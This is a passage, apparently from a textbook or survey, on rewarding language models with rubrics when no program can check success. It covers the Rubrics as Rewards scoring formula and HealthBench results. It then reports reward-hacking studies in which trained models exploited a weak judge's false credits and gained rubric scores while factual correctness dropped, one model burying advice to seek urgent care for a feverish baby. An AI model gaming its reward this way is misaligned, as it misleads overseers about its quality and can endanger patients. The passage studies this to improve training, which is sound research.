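| Tutoring | Lasting understanding | A later test without help | Motivation and untested knowledge |
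| News translation | Depends on the reader | Questions about the facts | Tone, emphasis and style |
| Fiction | No agreed goal | None | Almost everything |

A database query comes closest to having no value beyond its result, provided the check covers enough cases.

Tutoring has a clear goal, but learning is hard to measure quickly. If the reward depends on whether the student answers correctly during the lesson, the tutor can earn it by giving the answer away. A test a week later is much better evidence of learning, but it delays the reward and also reflects whatever else the student did that week.

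One could test a news translation by having a program or a reader use it to answer questions about who did what and when. A translation could pass this test and still turn a cautious statement into a blunt one or make a lively article dull. Fiction has no correct outcome to check, as a booking does. Sales or the number of readers who finish a story can be counted, but people also value books that are difficult, unpopular or unlike anything they would have asked for.

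How a text will be used matters more than its type. The ungrammatical question about Texas's neighbours that succeeded in Riezler and colleagues' experiment would fail in a newspaper. People can judge a program they will run once and delete almost entirely by its output, but a change to a shared project also has to be easy for others to maintain.

### Scoring a text with a rubric

When no program can check success, developers now often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each response. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer, and they supplement a check of the final answer when the quality of the reasoning also matters.

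Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric for every question, usually from a good reference answer. In the simplest version, a second model, the judge, decides whether the response *y* to a question *x* meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, this is an ordinary task-success reward.

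One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three more criteria are important, such as explaining why the first dose should be only part of the calculated amount. One is optional, and one concerns avoiding a common mistake. Each essential criterion has a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, the optional one 0.3 and the one for avoiding a mistake 0.9, so the seven weights total 5.3. A response that meets both essential criteria and avoids the mistake, but meets none of the other criteria, scores 2.9/5.3, or about 0.55.

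Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. For the rubric rewards in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up scores for each criterion.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
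| Likelihood training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics gave the best results, but just showing the judge a reference answer produced much of the gain. A rubric keeps the reference's information but not its wording, so a good answer in different words can still score well.

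HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. The results therefore show that rubric training raises scores on new rubrics, but not that doctors or patients would find the answers better.

### Why a rubric is again a proxy

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a response for something it doesn't contain, or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems by grading the same responses with both the judge used in training and a panel of three stronger models.

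When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medical training, the trained model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's errors. The whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. A better judge reduced the share of false credits to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

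The better judge did not solve the second problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it graded medical answers with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded them without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the contents of the rubrics explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, irrelevant or too long. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

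Adding up criteria can also let ordinary advice outweigh an urgent warning. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a parent to seek urgent care and 2 points for each of five ordinary pieces of advice. An answer with the warning and one piece of advice scores 7 out of 15. An answer that leaves out the warning but gives all the other advice scores 10.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in training. A small Qwen3 model's score on the type of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. One of them was that the answer should not bury the advice to get medical help. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help. A stronger penalty for moving away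 from the starting model restored the score on the doctors' criteria only when it stopped the model from learning.

The remedy was to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer met all of them and avoided a specified serious failure. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A model trained by likelihood on example answers scored higher than the untrained model. A language model graded the answers against all these criteria, so the drop in score might be larger or smaller if doctors did the grading.

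Other remedies change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in a rubric before it becomes a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step so the model can't keep optimising for the same list.

Rubrics worked better for writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised the small model's score from 49.2 to 64.6 on a general writing test and from 27.9 to 35.0 on a creative writing test. Likelihood training on example texts did about as well, scoring 63.9 and 35.5. Two judge models from different families, working without a rubric, preferred the rubric-trained model's writing in nearly every comparison. One possible reason is that writing tasks rarely have a single decisive requirement like the urgent warning, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Another is that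 the judges favor the same qualities as the models that wrote the rubrics. Only human readers could settle this, and the study didn't include any.
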